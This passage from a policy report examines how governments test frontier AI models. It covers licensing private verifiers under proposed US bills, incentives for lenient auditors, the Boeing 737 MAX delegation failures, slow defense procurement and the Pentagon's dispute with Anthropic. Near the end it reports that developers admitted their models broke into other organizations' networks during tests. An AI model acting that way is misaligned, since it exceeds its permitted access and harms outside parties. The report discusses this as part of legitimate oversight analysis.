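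The move separated AISI from the officials who had negotiated DSIT's partnership with Google, but it created a new conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office is now also responsible for getting civil servants to use AI, so a finding that a popular model was unsafe could disrupt that effort. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, also complained that DSIT had only just recovered from its creation in 2023 and that moving its responsibilities again would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus.

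No act of Parliament requires AISI to publish, so its openness depends mostly on habit and on ministers who tolerate it. CAISSI's experience suggests that such a habit can end quickly. A legal duty to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release would be a stronger safeguard. Details that could help an attacker could go in a classified annex. A director with a fixed term, whom the government could remove only for misconduct, would be harder to pressure. According to its summary, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would let the commerce secretary choose the director, and the summary mentions no fixed term.

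## Private testers licensed by government

CAISI can employ about 40 people on its current budget, and Congress decides every year whether to keep paying them. Private firms can hire faster and pay more, so several recent proposals would leave most of the testing to them, while government licenses the firms and checks their work. The firms' incentives would depend on who pays them, and the checks would do little good unless officials could tell good testing from bad.

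### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would now regulate. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the method open.
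2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome.
3. Each AI company has to hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete on price and on the quality of their methods.
5. The government measures the results, audits the regulators and takes away the licenses of those that fail.

Clark and Hadfield argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies could not be trusted to write their own. A market for testing would give private firms a reason to invent better tests, and those firms could change their methods without waiting for a new law. Clark and Hadfield also recognized that a private regulator might side with the companies that pay it, so the government has to keep checking the regulators.

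The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome. It can count car accidents, but the AI disasters that worry governments most are rare or have never happened. Suppose companies release 15 frontier models a year, each in use for one year, and three years pass without a catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for repeated tests, the government could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per model was below about 7% (3/45). That limit is far too loose to show whether a private regulator had done good work or had just been lucky. The government would therefore have to judge private AI regulators mainly by their methods, which takes much more expertise than counting accidents.

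### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The most detailed American version is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft relies on transparency and audits, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains, and does not require government approval before a model's release. Large developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They would then hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to check whether they followed the framework and whether it was good enough. IVOs would be private bodies licensed by CAISSI (the draft uses the center's earlier name, CAISI).

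In July the two sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and changed it considerably.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hire an IVO | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who checks that a developer follows its own framework | An IVO | Any competent outside auditor, once a year |
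| Who judges whether the framework is good enough | An IVO | An IVO, reporting at least every six months |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISSI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| An IVO whose methods are obsolete | May lose its license | Must lose its license |

The yearly compliance audit applies more widely, to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only a handful of companies are likely to need an IVO.

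An IVO would examine a developer's framework, management, risk monitoring and response to problems. It would also cover models the developer uses only internally, which the reviews under Executive Order 14409 can easily miss. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any serious limit on its access.

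The standard an IVO would apply is vague. A developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest IVOs could get the same test results for a model and still disagree about whether it passed, because they valued a medical breakthrough differently. Clark and Hadfield wanted the government to set the required outcome, but this definition leaves much of that choice to the private tester.

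The bill also gives IVOs broad immunity. If a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules is automatically immune. Without this protection, few firms would apply for a license, because a small testing firm could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and probably could not insure against one. But immunity also removes most of the threat of lawsuits, so the main penalty left for a careless IVO is losing its license.

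### Where the bill stands

Neither version is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House received the FRONTIER Act on July 23 and referred it to two committees, with no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

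The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. The new majority may not revive the old text unchanged. A House Democratic commission on AI criticized the June draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws, while Republicans said regulation could undermine innovation.

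Some states have moved in the same direction. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to undergo independent audits but does not license the auditors. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June. By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed it among the state statutes the federal bill targets. Virginia considered a licensing system close to the federal one but enacted a law, SB 384, that only orders a study. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit requirements, so it could end these experiments before anyone has compared the results.

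### Who pays the tester

A developer that chooses and pays its own tester can replace a strict one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this for compliance auditors by barring them and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and by barring payment that depends on the result. The section on IVOs contains no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. An IVO must prove its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a license, yet nearly all its income from assessments would come from that industry. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece for accountants, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification.

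A ban on result-based pay would not settle the matter anyway, because a developer can pay the full fee and hire someone else next year. Suppose an IVO has *k* clients that pay equal fees. A harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by *q*. A report that is too lenient has a chance *d* of being caught, in which case the IVO loses its license and all *k* clients. If money is all that matters, leniency pays when:

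d < q / k

With *q* at 20%, the government has to catch at least 7% of lenient reports to make honesty more profitable for an IVO with three clients, and 20% for an IVO with one. Many IVOs might have only one or two clients, because so few companies would need an IVO. Exposing IVOs to lawsuits would lower these thresholds, but the bill's immunity rules out most such lawsuits.

The threat of losing a license also has to be believable. After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms audited most big American companies, and officials had reason to worry about losing another. If only two IVOs could assess a frontier model, revoking one's license would give the other a monopoly. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, which would at least show whether there were too few.

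*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that changing who pays auditors can make a large difference. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Judgments about catastrophic risk are much harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but the payment system would work well for AI testing. Developers could pay into a pool, and the government could pick the IVO.

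An October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would avoid relying on developers' money. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers to assess the evaluation standards, providing an outside check on the NSA's hacking benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. These centers are independent organizations that do long-term work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would gain nothing from a developer's success. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

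| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Whom the tester may want to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI or CAISSI | Government | Taxpayers | Ministers or officials |
| Compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer, regardless of the result | Developer |
| IVO in the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Developer, and the licensing office |
| Federally funded research center | Defense Department | Taxpayers | Defense Department |

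The research centers have a different conflict of interest, because a center that criticized the NSA's benchmarks would be criticizing part of its own sponsor, the Defense Department. Using the centers still seems better than letting the NSA check itself, particularly if they could also send their findings to Congress. The centers also have secure buildings and experience with classified work, which a new private firm might need a year or more to acquire.

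The Federation of American Scientists admits that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks existing contracts make this manageable. The centers can check a benchmark before any new model arrives, which takes no time from the 30-day review, but if they also had to confirm each decision about a model, they would use up some of those 30 days.

### Are private testers faster?

Private firms can avoid the slowest steps in government testing, funding and hiring, which took up 16 of the 25 months in the earlier example. A firm with fees coming in can hire a specialist within weeks and buy compute the same day. Several firms working at once can also try different methods, and a government can see which methods find the most problems.

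Private testing has worked less well in practice than in theory. The Common Criteria laboratories increased the number of evaluations, but government validators still had to check their work and became a bottleneck. Scale AI's DualChem test appeared 20 months after the company and CAISSI announced their partnership. METR, which is also private, took 47 days to publish its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2. Private testers still have to wait for access, build good tasks and agree with the developer on what they can publish.

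Licensing also adds delays. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary about 6 months to write the rules, and reviewing the first applications might take another 3 months. A developer then has up to 12 months to hire an IVO, whose first report could come 6 months later. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first report would arrive 27 months after the bill became law. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release about 11 major models in that time, and models' hacking ability would grow more than 50-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Some companies would surely start earlier, but the bill doesn't require them to.

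Once the system was running, it could react fairly quickly. An IVO would have to report within seven days of concluding that new abilities had invalidated an earlier favorable finding. The developer would then have seven days to say what it would do, and the IVO another seven to judge the answer. The whole process would take up to three weeks, compared with 75 days between major OpenAI releases. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident.

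The rule on obsolete methods is harder to use. License applicants must explain how they will keep their tests up to date, but a single release can make a good test useless, as GPT-6 Astra did with Zero Energy. If the office revoked a license every time this happened, it would soon have no IVOs left. American administrative law also generally gives a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem first. Revocation is therefore more useful against a firm that has stopped trying to update its tests than as a way to keep tests current. For that, the government would do better to require IVOs to retire a test once the best models pass it, say, 90% of the time.

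### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator delegates work it no longer fully understands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this work at the company. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500.

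Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012. Its new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

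The official inquiries found failures at Boeing and the FAA:

- The Transportation Department's inspector general traced how the FAA gave up control. The agency had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.
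- A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who did the FAA's work.
- The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session, with a result Boeing classed as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded had felt undue pressure.

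In January 2021 Boeing also admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. No regulator can rule out deception, but an FAA with more engineers on the project would have had more chances to notice that MCAS had changed from a minor feature into a dangerous one.

Defenders of delegation point out that it had worked for decades. In the ten years before the FAA grounded the MAX, manufacturers' employees did most certification work, and accidents on scheduled US airlines killed only one passenger. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that delegation should continue. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better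 than any outsider could.

This is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, and Congress did not abolish it. In December 2020 it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in who could do its work. But the safe record came from an industry with a century of experience, mostly gradual design changes, and public investigations after every serious crash. That record is weaker evidence about a new kind of system such as MCAS. It may even have made Congress overconfident, since a law expanding delegation took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash. AI testing has no comparable record, and AI products change far more between versions than aircraft do.

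The FRONTIER Act differs from Boeing's arrangement in an important way, since an IVO's staff would not work for the developer. Some of the bill's reporting rules would also have helped with the MAX. An IVO would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first, and officials could demand the evidence behind it. But officials who cannot understand that evidence would gain little from the right to see it, even if the testers work for a separate organization.

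### What government has to know for itself

A government that licenses testers can leave most of the testing to them, but it needs people who can repeat some of it. It should not announce which assessments it will repeat, because an IVO that knew in advance could save its best work for those. If the government repeated one in five assessments and had an even chance of spotting each lenient one it repeated, it would catch 10% of lenient reports. In the earlier calculation, that is enough to make honesty more profitable for an IVO with three clients, but not for one with a single client.

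This would be affordable. Repeating the long hacking test with elicitation on 3 of 15 models a year would cost about $2.5 million in compute, and ten specialists at $250,000 each would cost another $2.5 million. The total of about $5 million is half of CAISSI's current budget and covers only hacking, but it is much less than the cost of testing every model in every field.

Officials also need regular access to new models, independent of the IVOs. Otherwise they will depend on the firm that profits from using a test to tell them that it is obsolete. At least a few officials should follow each major model as a whole, including its tools, its safeguards and late changes. At the FAA, knowledge of MCAS was divided among people who did not share what they knew with each other. When a model causes harm, the government needs its own investigators, because the IVO that approved the model will be under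 investigation too.

Keeping such people may be the hardest part, because IVOs would look for the same skills and could pay more. The office that supervises the licensing system could lose its staff to the IVOs it licenses. A licensing law should therefore include the June draft's higher pay for experts and its fees from the first day, since the new office would have to judge its first applicants before it had any experience of supervising IVOs.

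## Faster buying: what defense acquisition reform shows

A testing agency also has to buy tokens, servers, laboratory work and test questions from outside specialists, and federal purchasing can take longer than building the test. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tried for decades to buy technology faster, and Congress's auditors have measured many of the results. The department is also a far bigger customer of the AI companies than CAISSI could be. In 2026 it tried to use that position to get one company to change its terms, and the dispute is still in court.

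### From a stated need to a delivered product

The military buys most of its equipment in roughly this order:

1. An office writes down what it needs, and senior officers approve the request. This can take anywhere from a few months to two years.
2. The Army, Navy or Air Force puts the item into its five-year spending plan. It sends the plan to the defense secretary's staff about 15 months before the fiscal year starts.
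3. The staff reviews the plan, and the president sends a budget to Congress, usually in February.
4. Congress authorizes the program and appropriates the money, in theory by October 1.
5. Contracting officers invite bids, compare them and sign a contract, which commonly takes a year or more for a large purchase.
6. The contractor builds the product, testers try it out and security officials approve it for military networks.

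An office that notices a new need in December 2026 can normally aim for the fiscal 2029 budget, which starts 22 months later, in October 2028. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle would grow about 7-fold if it doubled every 8 months, or 26-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. The office therefore has to describe and price a product for models nobody has built yet. A stopgap budget would delay the start further.

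The money is also hard to redirect. Congress appropriates it in thousands of budget lines, and moving a large sum from one line to another needs approval from four committees. Congress also divides the money by purpose, with separate categories for developing, buying and running a product. That works for a ship, which the Navy designs, buys and then sails. But developers keep changing software while people use it, so officials can spend weeks deciding which category should pay for an update.

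These rules give managers a sensible reason to commit money too early. Legis1, summarizing work by GAO, explains that programs have to secure long-term money before military leaders fully understand what they need. If managers don't sign large contracts quickly, someone may move the money to another program. In June 2026, GAO called the result a "fail slow" pace and warned that equipment could be obsolete before it reached the field.

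GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major weapon programs now expect to take over 12 years on average to deliver a first working capability. GAO expects that average to rise, because several programs have delayed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. Most of these programs are building ships, aircraft, missiles or satellites, so the average is a poor guide to how long AI software would take. But software bought in the ordinary way has to wait for the same budget as these programs.

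Congress has a reasonable motive for keeping budget lines narrow. The Pentagon has had many bad projects, and legislators lose some of their power to stop one when they approve a broad fund that includes it.

### What each faster tool removes

An other transaction agreement is exempt from most standard purchasing rules. A company can keep its normal commercial accounts instead of setting up a special accounting system for the government, and can negotiate over who owns the software. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the department can order production without a second competition. The agreement does not provide money, though, and the product still needs security approval.

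The Defense Innovation Unit, which the department set up in Silicon Valley in 2015, built a faster competition around these agreements, called a "commercial solutions opening." GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the process. The unit publishes a problem instead of a detailed specification and gives companies about 10 days to respond, in at most about five pages or 15 slides. It invites the best companies to pitch, asks the strongest of those for full proposals and aims to sign agreements within 60 to 90 days. Those selected then spend 12 to 24 months on prototypes.

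According to a Defense Innovation Unit slide, 20 to 110 or more companies typically reply, 5 to 20 pitch, 1 to 5 build prototypes, and 1 or 2 go on to production. One project, for a military communications network in space, drew 132 proposals and led to nine agreements. Because the project's requirements weren't fixed, the unit could choose several approaches and add more as it learned.

The Software Acquisition Pathway, which dates from 2020, changes how a program manages its work after it receives funding. The program writes short statements of need instead of long requirements documents, and signs an agreement with the software's future users, who comment on each version. It is supposed to deliver usable software within a year of first spending money and release updates at least once a year after that. This is much faster than a weapon program but slow for AI, since OpenAI could release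 about five major models between yearly updates.

Flexible budget lines shorten the wait for money for projects that fit them. Since fiscal 2021, Congress has let a few software programs pay for development, purchase and operation from one line. It also gave the Defense Innovation Unit a $589 million line in fiscal 2024 that could cover testing, buying and modifying products, which helped raise the unit's funding from $185 million to $983 million in a year. A separate fund has put more than $925 million into helping small and newer suppliers start production, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Congress still decides every year how much to put into these lines.

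### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred way to develop software for weapon systems. He admitted in his memo that the department had struggled to move away from a process designed for hardware. An executive order in April directed the department to prefer commercial products and other transaction agreements.

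A broader overhaul followed in November. It told officials to manage related programs as a group, so they could shift attention and money between them, and to match the amount of testing to the size of the program. It also aimed to change how the military approves requirements. For software, commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements became the default, as the Defense Innovation Unit's director, Owen West, told Congress. In December, Congress wrote some of the same ideas into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the acquisition system to deliver quickly, favors commercial products and supports managing programs in groups.

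Hegseth reorganized the innovation offices in January 2026. In 2023, Congress had made the unit's director report directly to the defense secretary, but the unit now takes direction from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. In February, the department started a program to buy $1.1 billion of drones over 18 months. Companies compete in four rounds, military drone operators judge the results, and the department expects to buy more drones at lower prices in each round.

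It is too early to judge these changes by deliveries. GAO found in July that the department's development process was still slow and step-by-step after earlier reforms, and that the department had agreed to many of GAO's recommendations without fully carrying them out. Most of the programs GAO surveyed also had problems with their purchasing staff and were not replacing people who left. Simpler rules may make up for some of that loss, but the department still needs people to write the agreements and check the work.

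### Faster contracts and faster fielding

The Defense Innovation Unit signs contracts faster than most of the Pentagon but more slowly than it hoped. GAO found that 85% of the unit's awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 missed the 90-day target and that the average time was about 172 days. ExecutiveGov reports the unit's own figure for fiscal 2022 as 142 business days, or about 200 calendar days. Officials kept the 60-to-90-day target but told GAO it was an ideal they could not expect to reach soon. The 172-day average is still about half the time a typical large competition takes.

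The unit has been less successful after signing contracts. Of the 450 prototype awards it made in those years, 62 led to production awards. The unit prefers to cite the share of projects with a completed prototype that went into production, which was 51%. That measure is fairer because some of the prototypes were unfinished and others were competing for the same order. But a production award does not mean that many people use the product, and it can come years after the prototype. A Navy project for a small underwater drone finished its prototypes in 2019, and the Navy did not sign a production contract until 2023.

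In fiscal 2023, the unit made a record 90 awards, but only 10 products moved into military use, down from 17 the year before, according to Defense Daily. One year is weak evidence of a trend, since products that moved into use in 2023 probably won their first awards a year or two earlier. The figures do show that signing more contracts doesn't quickly produce more usable equipment.

In his testimony to Congress, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, West (2026) acknowledged that "rapid contracting alone is insufficient." Products get stuck waiting for security approval, access to classified systems or a place to test. The unit is working on a package of services to deal with these problems early. GAO also heard that even when a prototype works well, the office that wants it may not find long-term funding.

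The Pentagon's fast track for weapons has a different weakness: skipping steps cannot help much if engineers don't yet know how to build the product. Programs on the fast track are supposed to finish within five years, but 18 of the 40 that joined between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. GAO found that some ended without producing anything the military could use.

#### Replicator

Replicator was the Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy quickly and in large numbers. It began in August 2023 and aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones, within two years. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it seemed to have fielded only hundreds by the deadline, though the exact number is classified. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Congressional Research Service also counted hundreds and found that technical problems remained and costs were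 unclear.

A former director of the program, T.S. Allen, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and suggested that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop (2025). If so, the department had been much better at ordering drones than at getting them to troops. Replicator's supporters argue that its main achievement was changing how the department buys new technology. That may prove true, but it is much harder to measure than the original target, which had a number and a date. The Pentagon later moved the program from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new group under Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times.

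### Cost, competition and testing

The evidence on competition is fairly good. Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told Congress that the unit had made 531 awards to 411 companies by spring 2025. More than 91% of the companies were outside the traditional defense industry, and 32% of the awards went to companies new to defense work. Short proposals and ordinary accounts probably explain much of this, because a small software company cannot spend a year bidding for one contract.

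However, a company with a successful prototype can win the production order without competing again, even if a better product has appeared by then. This matters for AI because the best supplier can fall to third place within two years.

There is much less evidence on cost. The unit could not fully assess its own results because three of its five performance goals had no consistent targets, according to GAO. Other transaction agreements also usually give officials less information about a supplier's costs than traditional contracts do. Officials can compare prices while several companies are competing, but may struggle to judge a price when only one is left.

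A fast agreement can also lead the government to risk a very large sum on a weak product. In 2018 the Army used an other transaction agreement to have Microsoft develop a headset that shows soldiers maps and other information. In 2021 it followed with a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. Soldiers who tested the headset reported headaches and nausea. Legis1 counts three attempts to acquire the system over eight years.

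When more programs move quickly, an independent testing office has more work to do. Yet in May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office roughly in half. He said this would save money and remove duplication, and some weapons probably did go through overlapping tests. Buyers of AI evaluation tools should be especially careful, because a bad tool can still produce a plausible score.

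### One evaluation tool, two timelines

Suppose a military office decides in December 2026 that it needs software to run hacking tests on each new AI model inside a classified network. The table compares the ordinary path with a commercial solutions opening. The contracting time for the opening comes from GAO's average, and most of the other figures are rough estimates.

| Stage | Ordinary path | Commercial solutions opening |
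|---|---|---|
| Define the need and get approval | 6 months | 2 months |
| Wait for the fiscal 2029 budget | 16 months | 0, if a partner has money |
| Wait for a stopgap to end | 3 months | 0 |
| Choose a company and sign | 12 months | 6 months |
| Build and try out the tool | 12 months | 12 months |
| Get approval for the classified network | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 55 months | 26 months |
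| Finished | July 2031 | February 2029 |

At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about 22 major models during the ordinary purchase and about 10 during the faster one. An efficient office could cut the ordinary purchase to about 43 months by running the competition while it waited for its budget.

Most of the 29 months saved come from having money available at the start, and only six come from the faster contract. If the Defense Innovation Unit met its 90-day target, it would save less than three more months. An office that bought an existing tool and adapted it in three months would save nine months. One that used a network already approved for such software might save most of the last six months.

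The office still has to plan how to fund the tool after the prototype. If it asks for long-term money at the beginning, the fiscal 2029 budget should pay for the tool from about the time it is ready. If it waits until the prototype works, around August 2028, it will probably have missed the plans for fiscal 2030. Money from the fiscal 2031 budget would arrive in October 2030 at the earliest, so the finished tool could sit unused for 20 months, and its tests would be badly out of date by then.

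Ordinary budgets are wasteful because the office has to ask for money before it knows whether the tool works. A flexible fund is better because officials can decide after seeing the prototype and pay for it the same month.

### What a small testing agency can copy

A civilian agency like CAISI could copy the short proposals and open-ended problem statements almost unchanged. It could also ask bidders to run their tool on an existing model, and would learn more from that than from a written description. The Pentagon's drone program similarly has companies compete in front of the people who will fly the drones.

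Federal agencies can avoid much of the problem on purchases of up to $350,000, which qualify for simplified rules. The long hacking test described earlier would qualify at $168,000 but not at $840,000, its cost with elicitation, and agencies may not split a purchase to get under the limit. For larger jobs, CAISI could sign standing agreements with several testing firms in advance, then order specific work within days of a model's arrival.

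Congress decides which agencies may use other transaction agreements, on terms that vary. It has also let the General Services Administration and the Department of Homeland Security try a civilian version of the commercial solutions opening. A testing agency would benefit from clear authority to use both, and from funding that lasts at least two years. An agency that loses unspent funds every September may buy whatever it can order by then.

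It would need people who can judge what companies offer. One Defense Innovation Unit project uses commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation. The project's military partner told GAO that the AI industry was changing too fast for the partner to choose a supplier without the unit's help. A small agency could also receive more proposals than it has time to read. If three people each spent half an hour on every one of 132 proposals, they would need about 200 hours in total, or five weeks of one person's time.

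The Pentagon's size explains much of the rest. Companies work on its prototypes because they hope for large orders afterward, and the production deals that followed from the unit's projects could be worth more than $5.5 billion. The unit's military partners also supplied more than 90% of the money for its prototypes. CAISI has no such partners, and its $10 million budget is about 1% of what the unit had in fiscal 2024. It can use the same procedures, but it should expect fewer bidders and may have to pay the full cost of what it buys.

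### Buying from the frontier companies

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The four ceilings total $800 million, or 80 times CAISI's yearly budget, although the department may spend less. The awards were prototype other transaction agreements, which let the department avoid most of the standard purchasing rules (The Decoder).

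*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that Biddle's news outlet sued to obtain. The records cover prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to fighting wars. Many pages are heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell exactly what each company promised.

One contract passage relevant to testing states that AI companies can help the department understand the risks of their next models, "to avoid strategic surprise." CAISI depends on companies to volunteer this kind of information, but the Pentagon could ask for it as part of a purchase.

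Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that the companies are a good source. She points to their admissions that their models broke into other organizations' networks during tests. Her objection is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. The department should collect their forecasts and then have someone else test the models.

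### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic was already well established in the Pentagon when it signed its agreement. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had gone through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

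In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. At a meeting on February 24, he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model without restrictions.

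Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formalized the supply chain decision on March 3, and the department then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

#### The arguments

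The department's main argument is that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a weapon or tool within the law, without a supplier's veto. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argues that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over some lawful uses. WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

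Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that "any lawful use" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate. The company could not enforce its terms technically or see how the military used the model, so the restrictions depended entirely on the contract. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

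A buyer can reasonably insist on its own terms and a seller can reasonably refuse them, and both sides seem to accept this. Thayer writes that a company may decline the government's business, and the California court agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The dispute is over whether the government could then punish Anthropic by shutting it out of other companies' defense work.

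#### Two courts disagree

The department used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the first law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that officials had also considered declaring the company essential to national security and were still discussing work with it on its Mythos model.

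The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second law, which Congress passed in 2018. On September 25, it ruled 2–1 that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not violated the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Two of the judges had indicated their thinking at a hearing in May, where one called the model "a fundamental black box," Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

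On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

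The black-box argument could apply to any frontier model, so it is a weak reason for singling out one company. Lin's finding that the government conceded this point seems hard to rebut. But judges are usually reluctant to overrule the military on security, and the appeals court may give more weight to the department's loss of trust.

### How much leverage a buyer has

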